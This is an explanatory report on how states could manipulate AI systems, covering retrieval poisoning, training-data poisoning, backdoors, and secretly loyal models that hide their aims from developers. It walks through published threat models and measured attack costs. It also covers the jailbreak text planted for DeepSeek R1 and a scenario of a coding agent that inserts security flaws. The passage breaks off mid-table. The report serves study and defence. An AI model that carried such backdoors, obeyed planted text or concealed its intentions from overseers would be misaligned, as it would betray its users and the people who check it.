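# How States Manipulate AI Systems to Destabilise Societies and Infrastructure

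## What it means for a state to manipulate an AI system

A state manipulates an AI system when it deliberately changes what the system learns, reads or measures so that the system's output serves the state. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, describes a test in which researchers asked a model from the French company Mistral whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The model answered yes, relying on a claim by the Russian defence ministry, although Russia had not taken the village.

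The ministry issued a statement, Russian state media carried it, and other outlets had no reason to cover an event that had not happened. The model searched the web and repeated what it found, so nobody had to break into Mistral's computers. GDI calls such a gap in coverage a data void, meaning a topic with few or no reliable pages to compete with planted ones.

This report is about states targeting AI systems. Much other writing about states and AI is about governments using AI to produce propaganda, fake video or malware. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the same distinction in its 2024 guidelines for critical infrastructure. According to SecurityWeek's summary, the guidelines separate attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. Failures matter too, because a model can repeat a falsehood or misread a sensor without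 any attacker.

When a state spreads propaganda as text, the intended reader usually determines whether it is manipulating an AI system or only using one. A propagandist who has a chatbot write an article for voters is using the chatbot, but one who writes an article for chatbots to pick up is manipulating them. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, calls the second practice LLM grooming (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the project suspected the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, of doing this.

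### From training to use

An AI system passes through several stages before anyone relies on it, and what an outsider can change differs at each. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists eight stages. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang object to using the word "poisoning" on its own, since an attacker might poison training data, a document store, a tool's description or a monitoring log. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attackers by what they control: the training data, the model itself, the documents a model reads while it works, or only the questions it receives.

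Developers start by collecting training data, the material a model learns from before its release. For language models, much of it comes from the public web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anyone can write on the web, so anyone can try data poisoning, which means deliberately placing material where a model will learn from it to change the model's behaviour. An outsider can publish new pages, edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, or buy expired web addresses that published datasets still point to and put new content there. Australia's cyber security centre, with American, British and New Zealand agencies, estimated that poisoning a dataset through expired addresses costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some (ASD's ACSC, 2025).

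In pretraining, the developer's computers process the collected text and set the weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. An outsider does not control this process and can only hope that the planted text survives the developer's filters and affects the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls this method "spray and pray" and reports a case in which it worked. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories from which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned, and users could then get around the model's safety rules.

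Developers next fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples and human ratings, which teach it how to answer. Most of this material is private. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that anyone can put text on the web for pretraining, but tampering with the later stages takes access that ordinary web users lack. However, developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, as Souly and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Banerjee and Aarne add that if a company trains its model on users' reactions, outsiders could prompt the model to give slanted answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

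Poisoned data in pretraining or fine-tuning can also install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model meets a particular trigger. The attacker wants the model to behave normally otherwise, so that ordinary testing doesn't reveal it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on the problem, gives the example of software that monitors a network for intruders. An attacker poisons its training data so that it learns to ignore traffic carrying a hidden mark while still detecting other intruders.

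After training a model, a developer may keep the weights private and sell access, or release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An outsider can alter a published model and upload the altered copy, or tamper with the software that loads it. These are supply-chain risks, which arise from the data, models, software packages and services that the builders of an AI system take from outside. The original supplier is better placed than any intruder to compromise a model, since it can build in a backdoor before release. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned the model.

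Many chatbots search for web pages or documents and read them before answering, a step called retrieval. Retrieval poisoning means planting pages for chatbots to find and repeat, without changing the model itself. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted a joke page on his own website claiming that he was a great hot dog eater. Futurism reported that less than 24 hours later ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. When some answers noted that the page might be a joke, Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, which seemed to make the deception more effective. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain explained that the method is attractive because a search engine sends people to the page itself, where they can see who is making the claim, while a chatbot only sometimes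 shows a link.

People easily confuse poisoning a model's training data with poisoning the web pages it finds through search. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) discussed the hot-dog prank under the headline *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the prank almost certainly worked through search, because chatbots repeated the page within a day and developers do not retrain their models that quickly. The difference matters to defenders because a company can block a bad website at once, while text that has shaped a model's weights stays there until the company retrains the model, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

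Some AI models work as agents that can open files, read email, run code and send messages. A language model receives data and instructions both as text, so a sentence hidden in an email or a web page can work as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The danger depends on what the agent has permission to do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that text that is harmless in a closed-off chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

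Other systems take in prices, sensor readings or counts of social media posts rather than text, and turn them into a forecast, a label or an alarm. Vassilev and colleagues call this predictive AI and note that it still dominates industrial use. An outsider can leave the model unchanged and falsify its inputs, for example by placing misleading orders in a market or altering a meter reading. In the best-known example Vassilev and colleagues give, small changes to the image of a stop sign make software classify it as a speed-limit sign.

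### What sets a state apart

Little of this requires a government. A reporter did it for a joke, Pliny worked alone, and almost anyone can afford $60. So a successful manipulation is not, by itself, evidence that a state was involved.

States have more money and patience than other attackers. Text planted for pretraining may take a year or longer to have any effect, if it ever does, so it is a poor investment for criminals. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of main threats because ransomware and data theft pay better and demand less skill. They expect terrorist groups to have the motive but to manage only crude attacks. States can break into well-defended companies or recruit employees there, and the diplomatic consequences of getting caught are their main restraint. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers, based on motive and precedent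 rather than a count of incidents, and they write with threats to the United States in mind. One precedent they cite is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, so the capability is not limited to US adversaries.

A government also has legal power over the companies on its own territory. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that in 2024 Igor Ashmanov, a member of Russia's Human Rights Council, complained that children were getting two accounts of the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha when they should get one answer, and that former president Dmitry Medvedev called the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex a "terrible coward". Euronews (2026) reported that Yandex's chatbot Alice refused to answer questions in English about Russian disinformation narratives in a January 2026 test by the research group Policy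 Genome. The refusals are consistent with political pressure, but this evidence doesn't show that anyone ordered them. A company that fears its government may restrict its chatbot without being told to.

A state that controls media outlets can publish one claim through several of them, and a chatbot may then treat them as several sources. The state can also hire people whom it can later disown. DFRLab describes Glassbridge, a set of interconnected Chinese public relations firms that republish Chinese state media under other names. Their websites also carry press releases for paying commercial customers, so a page on one of them might be government work or an ordinary advertisement.

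### Proving that a state is responsible

Arrangements like these make attribution, or establishing who is behind an operation, slow and often inconclusive. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from a NATO-accredited centre and a Ukrainian government one, divides the evidence into three types. Technical evidence includes who registered a website and where it is hosted. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, such as whether a set of accounts posts the same text in the same minute. Contextual evidence concerns the content and whose interests it serves. It proves little on its own, since many people repeat a government's line because they believe it.

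The strength of technical evidence varies greatly from case to case. One website that had spread a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain was registered to a "private person", shared an internet address with about 1,700 other sites, and used free security certificates. Harmless websites have all these features too, so the findings carried weight only when combined with the site's known association with Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The evidence was stronger for the replacement sites that appeared after the European Union banned the Russian state broadcaster RT in 2022. Some of them used RT's own name servers and sent visitor data to the same Google Analytics account as RT's known sites, which is very hard to explain as coincidence.

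Even a well-supported attribution can leave the government's role unclear. Smith and colleagues adapt a ten-step scale from research on cyberattacks to describe that role. At one end, a state forbids an operation and helps to stop it. Further along, it ignores the operation, encourages it, gives it informal support, coordinates it, or orders a proxy to carry it out. At the far end, the state's own staff carry it out. "Russia did it" could describe most of these steps. Statements of confidence can also be ambiguous, since a likelihood of 60 to 79 per cent counts as "medium" on one scale they compare and "high" on another.

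AI makes manipulation harder to trace. A website has an owner, a server and a registration date, but none of these are visible in the answers of a model trained on its text. An answer that suits a government may come from planted pages, the government's ordinary press releases, a lack of other coverage, or choices the developer made in training.

### Attempt, entry, effect and harm

A piece of evidence can have many explanations, so it helps to be strict about what it establishes. The claim that a state manipulated an AI system can mean any of four things.

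| Level | What happened | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | A state tried to influence an AI system | Contracts, leaked plans or crawler-friendly websites, with a link to the state |
| Entry | The state's material got in | Planted pages in a training dataset, or among the pages a chatbot read |
| Effect | The system's output changed | Repeated tests that compare output with and without the material |
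| Harm | Damage followed in the world | A decision, loss or failure that investigators can trace to the changed output |

Suppose a government wants people in a neighbouring country to distrust a dam. It pays a marketing firm to set up 300 websites with articles about nonexistent cracks in the concrete. A journalist obtains the contract, which lists "AI assistants" among the intended audiences. This establishes an attempt to manipulate AI systems. A university team then finds 4,000 of the articles in the web archive Common Crawl, and a newspaper runs the headline "Foreign power poisons AI models". Developers filter what they take from such archives, so the team has shown that the articles entered the archive, but not that any model learned from them.

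Next, a research group asks a chatbot that searches the web 20 questions about the dam. Three answers mention the cracks and link to one of the 300 sites. When the group blocks those sites, none of the answers do. This is fair evidence that the sites affected one chatbot's answers in one week. A minister then tells parliament that AI has caused panic about the dam. Supporting that claim would require finding residents who moved away, or an operator who lowered the water, and showing that they acted on the chatbot's answer rather than on something a neighbour told them. Every finding in this story is accurate, but each time people quote one, they use it to support a stronger claim than it justifies.

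Readers can make the same mistake with real research. When the American Sunlight Project announced its report on the Pravda network, it wrote of the "likelihood" that the network's content was flooding training data. Without that word, an inference about what entered the data would read as a finding. DFRLab later examined a site from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages, but when the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, the openings of articles to complete, it reproduced none of the site's content. The test cannot rule out subtler influence, since a model may absorb a claim without memorising the text, but it shows that a count of archived pages reveals little about a model.

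An effect can also occur without a demonstrated attempt to cause it. The Russian defence ministry may have written its statement about Volnoye only for newspaper readers at home. The effect was also inconsistent. GDI's researchers asked Mistral's model the question eight times and got four kinds of answer, one of which did not repeat the claim.

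## The published threat models

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can reach and change. Without one it is hard to assess a warning that states could poison AI, because an attacker can poison a chatbot's search results with a website but would probably need a spy to poison a private training dataset. Four publications from 2025 and 2026 give threat models detailed enough to compare. One is NIST's taxonomy, and the others come from two American think tanks and an Israeli one. They describe largely the same methods but offer little evidence that states have used them.

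### Sorting attacks by what the attacker controls

The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge of the system. It does not start from a particular enemy.

Suppose the false answer about Volnoye had been the result of an attack, in which the Russian defence ministry wrote its statement for Mistral's model to find. The attack would come at the deployment stage, after training. Its goal would be an integrity violation, meaning that the system produces output that suits the attacker instead of doing its job. The ministry would need only "resource control", the ability to change a document that the model reads while it works. It would not need to know anything about the model's internals, so this could be a black-box attack. Attackers with other goals might try to make a system unavailable, extract private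 information from it, or get round the restrictions its developer has set.

In a white-box attack, the researcher knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. Vassilev and colleagues explain that such attacks test how a system holds up in the worst case, and they consider black-box attacks the most practical. A white-box success in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence about what a foreign intelligence service could do from outside.

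To use a backdoor, an attacker must plant a trigger in the training data and later show the same trigger to the finished model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires control over both the training data and the model's input. For example, a state that hid a trigger in an enemy drone's vision software would also have to paint the matching mark on its own vehicles.

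The taxonomy does not rank attackers or estimate damage to a country. Its evidence is mostly academic research. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require some control over training. They list three documented cases. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which caused the scanning service VirusTotal to misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from new material after release, so the attackers could influence their training directly. The taxonomy does not attribute any of the three attacks to a government.

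### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, classify attacks by the attacker's purpose. Sabotage makes a model worse, for example less intelligent or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it work for somebody else. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because a damaged model scores badly on standard tests. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to attempt sabotage at present, but would expect it if AI became central to weapons development, which they consider plausible soon.

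One published threat model divides subversion into three grades. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as an AI model that favours the Chinese Communist Party on every topic. An evaluator can find this bias by asking many political questions, since it appears without a trigger. Removing it is harder, because developers struggle to trace a bias to particular training examples and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

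Basic backdoors are the middle grade. A model might write insecure code when it recognises a government project, or a drone might fail to engage vehicles with a certain mark. Banerjee and Aarne consider such backdoors already feasible, citing laboratory work. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned bad behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones.

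The most serious kind of subversion is a secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model would pursue the attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger, choosing its own methods and adapting its behaviour to avoid detection. The attacker might use the same poisoning technique as for a simple backdoor, but the model would have to be more capable. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time could not yet scheme for an attacker but might soon be able to. Developers have since replaced those models with stronger ones.

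The evidence for secret loyalties is indirect. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which models hid their intentions from their developers, but no outside attacker had directed those models. They also doubt whether poisoning public pretraining data could produce a secret loyalty, which may require more precise changes than an outsider can make. If it does, the attack they fear most would need someone inside the company.

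Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data as the main route for both sabotage and subversion, largely by ruling out alternatives. An intruder who set some of a model's weights to zero would leave the zeros behind as evidence. Adding random noise would make the model's error jump, which developers could spot by comparing the model with saved copies. The argument is weaker against an intruder who replaces the real model with a poisoned copy trained elsewhere, and Banerjee and Aarne say this concerns them too. They leave out attacks on the software that runs training, although they find those "quite plausible". Their ranking therefore covers only attacks on the model and its data, and doesn't show that poisoning is the easiest way to harm an AI company.

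An insider has an advantage over someone who plants text on the public web, because they could read the company's filters and tailor examples for the later training stages to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check the data for these stages less carefully. They cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

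### A compromised coding agent in 2028

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional attack by Chinese intelligence on an American coding agent, an AI system that writes software. The table separates the parts with some support from the parts they imagined.

| Step in the scenario | Has anyone shown it to be possible? |
|---|---|
| By late 2028, AI writes about 95% of new code at top US technology companies | Largely. Major companies already reported 25–30%, and the creator of the coding tool Claude Code reported 100% for personal contributions in December 2025 |
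| Chinese operatives trick engineers at an AI company into giving up their credentials and gain lasting access | Yes, as ordinary espionage |
| The operatives work out what kinds of data pass the company's filters | Plausible with that access, but Banerjee and Aarne cite no example |
| They flood public code repositories with such data, and the next model learns from it | Partly. The DeepSeek R1 case is the nearest example, and researchers have installed backdoors in smaller models with 250 documents |
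| The agent adds subtle security flaws when it sees signs of American code, but rarely enough to pass for normal error | Partly. Researchers have poisoned code models into suggesting insecure code, but Banerjee and Aarne cite no test that combines so broad a trigger with so low a rate in a leading model |
| Banks, defence contractors and agencies deploy the code within weeks | Fast adoption is realistic, but nobody knows how many of the flaws reviewers would catch |
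| Chinese intelligence uses the flaws to take control of financial, military and industrial systems | No |
| The company discovers the backdoor after nine months, and the country has to rewrite years of software | No, this is conjecture |

The scenario shows why a state would want to compromise a coding agent. Intelligence services already spend heavily on finding flaws in one program at a time, and a compromised agent would produce flaws in thousands. But the attack works only if every step succeeds, and Banerjee and Aarne don't estimate the probability of any step.

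The step after deployment looks especially hard. The agent would scatter its flaws through private code that the operatives cannot read, so they would still have to find out which systems had which flaws. The size of the disaster also depends on how much code the compromised agent has written, and the story's assumption about this changes. A handful of agents write most American code at the start, but by the end the compromised one has written nearly all of it.

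Banerjee and Aarne consider how the operatives might keep the backdoor from showing up in the company's own tests. Chinese agents inside Western companies could slip a secret passphrase into chosen files, and the coding agent would misbehave only there. Alternatively, the backdoor could require two signs at once, such as American code and a particular company's name. Both options would make the backdoor harder to find but reduce the number of systems it reached.

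### The text planted for DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on AI integrity "are already happening in the wild". Their only example is the text that Pliny the Liberator planted for DeepSeek R1, and their source for it is a write-up that Pliny co-wrote.

Two checks that Banerjee and Aarne do not describe would strengthen the case. One is to test the model with web search turned off, because a model that can search might have read the planted text while answering rather than learned it in training. The other is to try similar phrases that Pliny never planted. If those worked just as well, the planted text would not explain the result.

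Even on the most favourable reading, the DeepSeek case is a limited precedent for a state attack. The user who benefited wanted the model to ignore its rules and knew what to type. In the 2028 scenario, the model has to work against unsuspecting users for months. Banerjee and Aarne add that a coordinated campaign by a state could do far more damage than one person did. That may be right, but the case is evidence only that the first step takes few resources. On the four-level scale, it is an individual's attempt with a reported effect on output and no known harm.

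### Poisoning that waits for a crisis

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) focuses on how a small change to data could affect the decisions of a general or a minister. It was published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, with support from the country's cyber directorate and defence ministry. Hershkovitz compares an AI system to a three-storey building. Data enters at the bottom, the algorithm in the middle turns it into learned behaviour, and people at the top act on the results. An altered dataset could skew a model's weights and, through them, an intelligence assessment. Unlike propaganda, which has to reach the person it is meant to persuade, the planted material could have this effect without the analyst who wrote the assessment ever seeing it.

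Hershkovitz expects states to use poisoning to weaken confidence in AI-assisted intelligence and disrupt military decisions, often through contractors they can disown. States might also place agents in foreign laboratories to insert poisoned data by hand. Hershkovitz also predicts damage to hospitals, power grids and financial markets. Satellites are a particular worry because a poisoned system for classifying satellite images could run for months before anyone could check its results against conditions on the ground.

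The most distinctive part of this threat model is dormant poisoning. The attacker installs a backdoor long before a conflict and chooses a trigger that will not appear in peacetime. Hershkovitz suggests a pattern on enemy vehicles, a type of radio interference that occurs only in war, or a prompt that commanders use only on certain missions. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor because they would never include the trigger, and other agencies might adopt the same model before then, spreading the backdoor further. Once triggered, the failure would look like a normal error. The defender could not have deterred the attack because it didn't know about it.

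This strategy is coherent but difficult to carry out. The attacker must predict what a sensor will record in a future war well enough to put it into training data now, and the backdoor must survive every update until then. Research on survival is mixed. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues reports that some backdoors persist when users fine-tune a model, but that in federated learning, where many devices train one shared model, most fade once the attacker's devices stop taking part regularly.

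Hershkovitz supports the idea of dormant backdoors in government systems with research papers and cites no discovered example. The lack of a discovery doesn't prove much, since a good backdoor would be hard to find, but it isn't evidence for the threat either.

The primer also illustrates poisoning with a poorly fitting example. Hershkovitz uses a sticker that makes software misread a stop sign to show how a trigger can activate latent poisoning. But Vassilev and colleagues list misread stop signs among attacks that change the input image, which work on unpoisoned models.

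### One state among four cases

The primer's executive summary calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but Hershkovitz writes in the chapter on training that attacks on the stages of training "remain largely theoretical in deployed LLMs". These statements are difficult to reconcile, so the first claim depends heavily on the four cases that Hershkovitz presents as real-world incidents.

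Twitter users fed Microsoft's chatbot Tay offensive messages until it posted racist statements and denied the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours of launch. The attack worked, but Microsoft blamed "a subset of people", and Hershkovitz gives no evidence that a government was behind them.

The second case concerns Wikipedia and LAION, a public dataset that lists images on the web. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich demonstrated how to poison Wikipedia data through well-timed edits and LAION by buying expired web addresses. They estimated that the edits could poison at least 6.5% of the English Wikipedia's documents. Hershkovitz introduces this as poisoning by "technically sophisticated adversaries", but it was the researchers' own demonstration. They showed that such poisoning is possible and affordable, but did not show that any state had tried it.

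The third case is a laboratory experiment too. In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues poisoned the training data of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that can kill at the wrong dose. The attack changed the doses for three quarters of the patients by an average of about 93%. The patients were records in a research dataset, so nobody received a wrong dose. Hershkovitz lists the experiment under a heading about real-world cases but says plainly in the text that it was a controlled study.

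The last of the four, the Pravda network, is the only one that involves a state-linked operation. Hershkovitz cites investigations that found more than 1,900 links to the network's sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. This is good evidence that the material entered Wikipedia. Hershkovitz also writes that the operation successfully poisons AI training data, citing chatbots that gave no warning when people asked about the network's content. But a missing warning does not show what a model learned in training, since the chatbot may have no rule for such sites.

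Hershkovitz also writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and other groups that work alongside states, but the primer names none of the incidents. One of the works it cites there is the NIST taxonomy, which documents three cases, none linked to a named state.

### How much is ordinary data security

In the Atlantic Council report *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) argues that people exaggerate how new these problems are. The report divides the data side of AI into seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, weights, and the APIs and SDKs that let other programs use a model. Sherman complains that policymakers focus on one component at a time. In about 2018 they cared mostly about the quantity of training data, and now they care mostly about weights.

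Many of the risks to these components are familiar. A hacker may copy weights from a server, an employee may open a dataset without permission, or a foreign agency may intercept test data on its way to a cloud provider. Encryption, access controls and monitoring already address such problems, and standards bodies have published detailed instructions. Sherman worries that if officials treat AI data as entirely new, they will neglect protections that many organisations still lack.

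Sherman makes two exceptions, for poisoned training data and for backdoors in neural networks. Access controls can stop somebody from altering a web page after a company has downloaded it, but they don't help if the page was already false. Companies need ways to filter the data and test the model's behaviour. Sherman says general defences against backdoors need more research.

In the 2028 scenario, the operatives begin with ordinary espionage, which ordinary security could stop. If the AI company protected its engineers' accounts and limited access to its filters, the operatives could still publish poisoned code, but they would not know what the filters let through. They would have to rely on the "spray and pray" approach that Banerjee and Aarne describe, which would make the attack much less reliable but still possible.

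The argument applies less well to planted web pages that a chatbot reads while answering. Sherman's seven components do not include such pages, and the report leaves out AI agents because of their complexity. Mistral's model repeated the claim about Volnoye without anyone stealing a password or altering a dataset, so encryption would not have prevented it.

Sherman discusses attackers using a common US government formula in which risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence. In one hypothetical example, a Chinese military hacker wants to steal a start-up's image-recognition weights, and the start-up stores false copies to confuse the hacker. This example concerns theft rather than manipulation. When discussing poisoning, Sherman names the Chinese government as an example of a persistent and well-funded attacker but describes no incident. Sherman's more practical suggestion is to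 investigate suppliers. For instance, a university that hosts a public dataset may not have made it, and may let strangers upload anything to it.

### The four models side by side

These publications share sources, so their agreement is weaker support than it might seem. Hershkovitz and Sherman both rely on the NIST taxonomy when they discuss poisoning. The 2023 experiment on web datasets appears in both the taxonomy and the primer, and Hershkovitz uses the same 250-document result as Banerjee and Aarne.

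| | Vassilev and colleagues | Banerjee and Aarne | Hershkovitz | Sherman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone, with no ranking | States above all, also insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems | States and their contractors, insiders, criminals, activists and others | States, criminals, competitors and careless staff |
| Goal | Disrupt a system, change its output, extract information or enable misuse | Weaken a model or make it serve the attacker | Distort decisions and erode trust | Steal, leak or corrupt data and models |
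| Access needed | Ranges from ordinary queries to control of training | None for public pretraining data, inside access for most later data | Often none, sometimes an insider | Depends on the component |
| Main route | Poisoned data or models, planted documents, altered inputs | Poisoned training data | Poisoned data, including documents that models retrieve | Weak security, poisoned data and untrustworthy suppliers |
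| Predicted damage | Wrong, unavailable or leaked output | Insecure software, failed weapons and biased advice to government | Failures in defence and public services, possibly timed for a crisis | Stolen technology, privacy breaches and faulty models |
| Evidence offered | Academic research and three real cases with no named state | Laboratory work, one individual's planted text and past state cyberattacks | Two research demonstrations, one case of trolling and one state-linked network | Existing security standards, academic research and hypothetical examples |

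## How planted text reaches a model's training data

All four threat models include poisoned training data, but text planted on a web page has to get through several steps before it affects a model. A crawler has to fetch the page, software has to extract the text, and the developer's filters have to let it through. Training on the text then has to change the model in a way that later training doesn't undo. Researchers have measured most of these steps, usually on small models and public datasets. So far it looks fairly easy to get some text into a training dataset and much harder to change what a finished chatbot tells people.

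### From web page to dataset

Many developers start with Common Crawl, which reports that its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) notes that the organisation deliberately does not clean up what it collects. Developers therefore usually train on filtered versions, such as C4 and FineWeb.

Common Crawl's crawler saves the raw HTML that a website's server sends but does not run the page's scripts. If a page needs a script to display its text, the archived copy lacks that text. Extraction software then removes menus and other clutter from the saved page. Next, the developer applies simple rules to drop pages that are very short, repetitive or full of symbols, a language filter to drop pages in unwanted languages, and a trained classifier to score the rest for quality. Most developers also remove near-duplicates.

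These filters discard most of the web. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 8.7% of a raw sample of Common Crawl passed a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, partly because only 28% of the sample was in English. A state that publishes a thousand pages could easily lose most of them for reasons unrelated to their message.

### The odds for a planted comment

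A state does not need its own websites, because it can post comments on other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in training data. Their attacker has no inside access and uses software that posts comments automatically. They write the chance of success as a product:

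P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first term is the chance that an outsider can put text on a given page. The second is the chance that this text is still present after crawling and extraction, and the third is the chance that it then passes the filters.

To estimate the first term, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections and found them on 3.4%. They did not post anything on live sites. Instead they took saved copies of pages and replaced real comments with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. They then applied the filters behind Dolma 3, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. The general rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained, which makes 5.5% overall. So:

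P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wants 250 planted documents in the final dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and think an attacker could do this with automated commenting.

The figure of 190,000 could be too high or too low. It assumes that the attacker tries pages at random, and most pages have no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with one would need about 6,300 comments if every comment were published. But many would not be, since only about 23% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' survey of comment platforms let people post without an account. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments, which the estimate doesn't account for. The crawler also has to visit while the comment is still there.

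Careful wording barely helps a planted comment get through the filters on training data. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters score a whole page, so a comment usually passes or fails with the article above it. A comment's content matters just as little; for example, one claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter.

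Graf and colleagues also compared the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison slightly overstates an attacker's reach, because to poison 0.13% of a crawl the size of October's, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section, about 73 million pages.

Online adverts fail to plant text in training data, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of websites at once. The ad network's script fills the space only after the page has loaded, and Common Crawl does not run scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl and found that about 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert. When they visited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that runs scripts, most of the adverts appeared, but in frames that the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. The few slots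 that yielded text contained only Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code.

### What 250 documents did

Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. For that study, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

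Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the training data. The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

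DFRLab cites this result as evidence that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of large models, but the backdoor affects only answers to prompts that contain the trigger. A state that wants chatbots to repeat a claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine gains nothing from such a backdoor, because people who ask about the laboratories will not type the trigger.

Changing a model's belief is also a different task from planting a backdoor. The trigger phrase had little or no other text about it, so the model learned practically everything it knew about the phrase from the poisoned documents. A claim about the laboratories has to compete with everything else in the training data on the subject. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survived later tuning, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. In a second experiment, they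 trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

The 250 documents were also much longer than web comments, averaging 1,680 tokens compared with about 50 for a comment of 37.5 words. So 250 surviving comments would contain about a thirtieth as much text, and nobody has shown that this is enough to make a model produce even gibberish.

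Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. This removes backdoors much more reliably than propaganda. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of poisoned text in pages and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the pages. The gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger phrase meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7%, while plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

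### Trying to shift a preference

Graf and colleagues tested such claims using three pairs of rival companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company, mixed 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all training tokens. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, then tuned them on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. At both stages, they checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the first company or to the same answer with the names swapped.

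The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a poisoned model preferred the attacker's company than an unpoisoned model of the same size did.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
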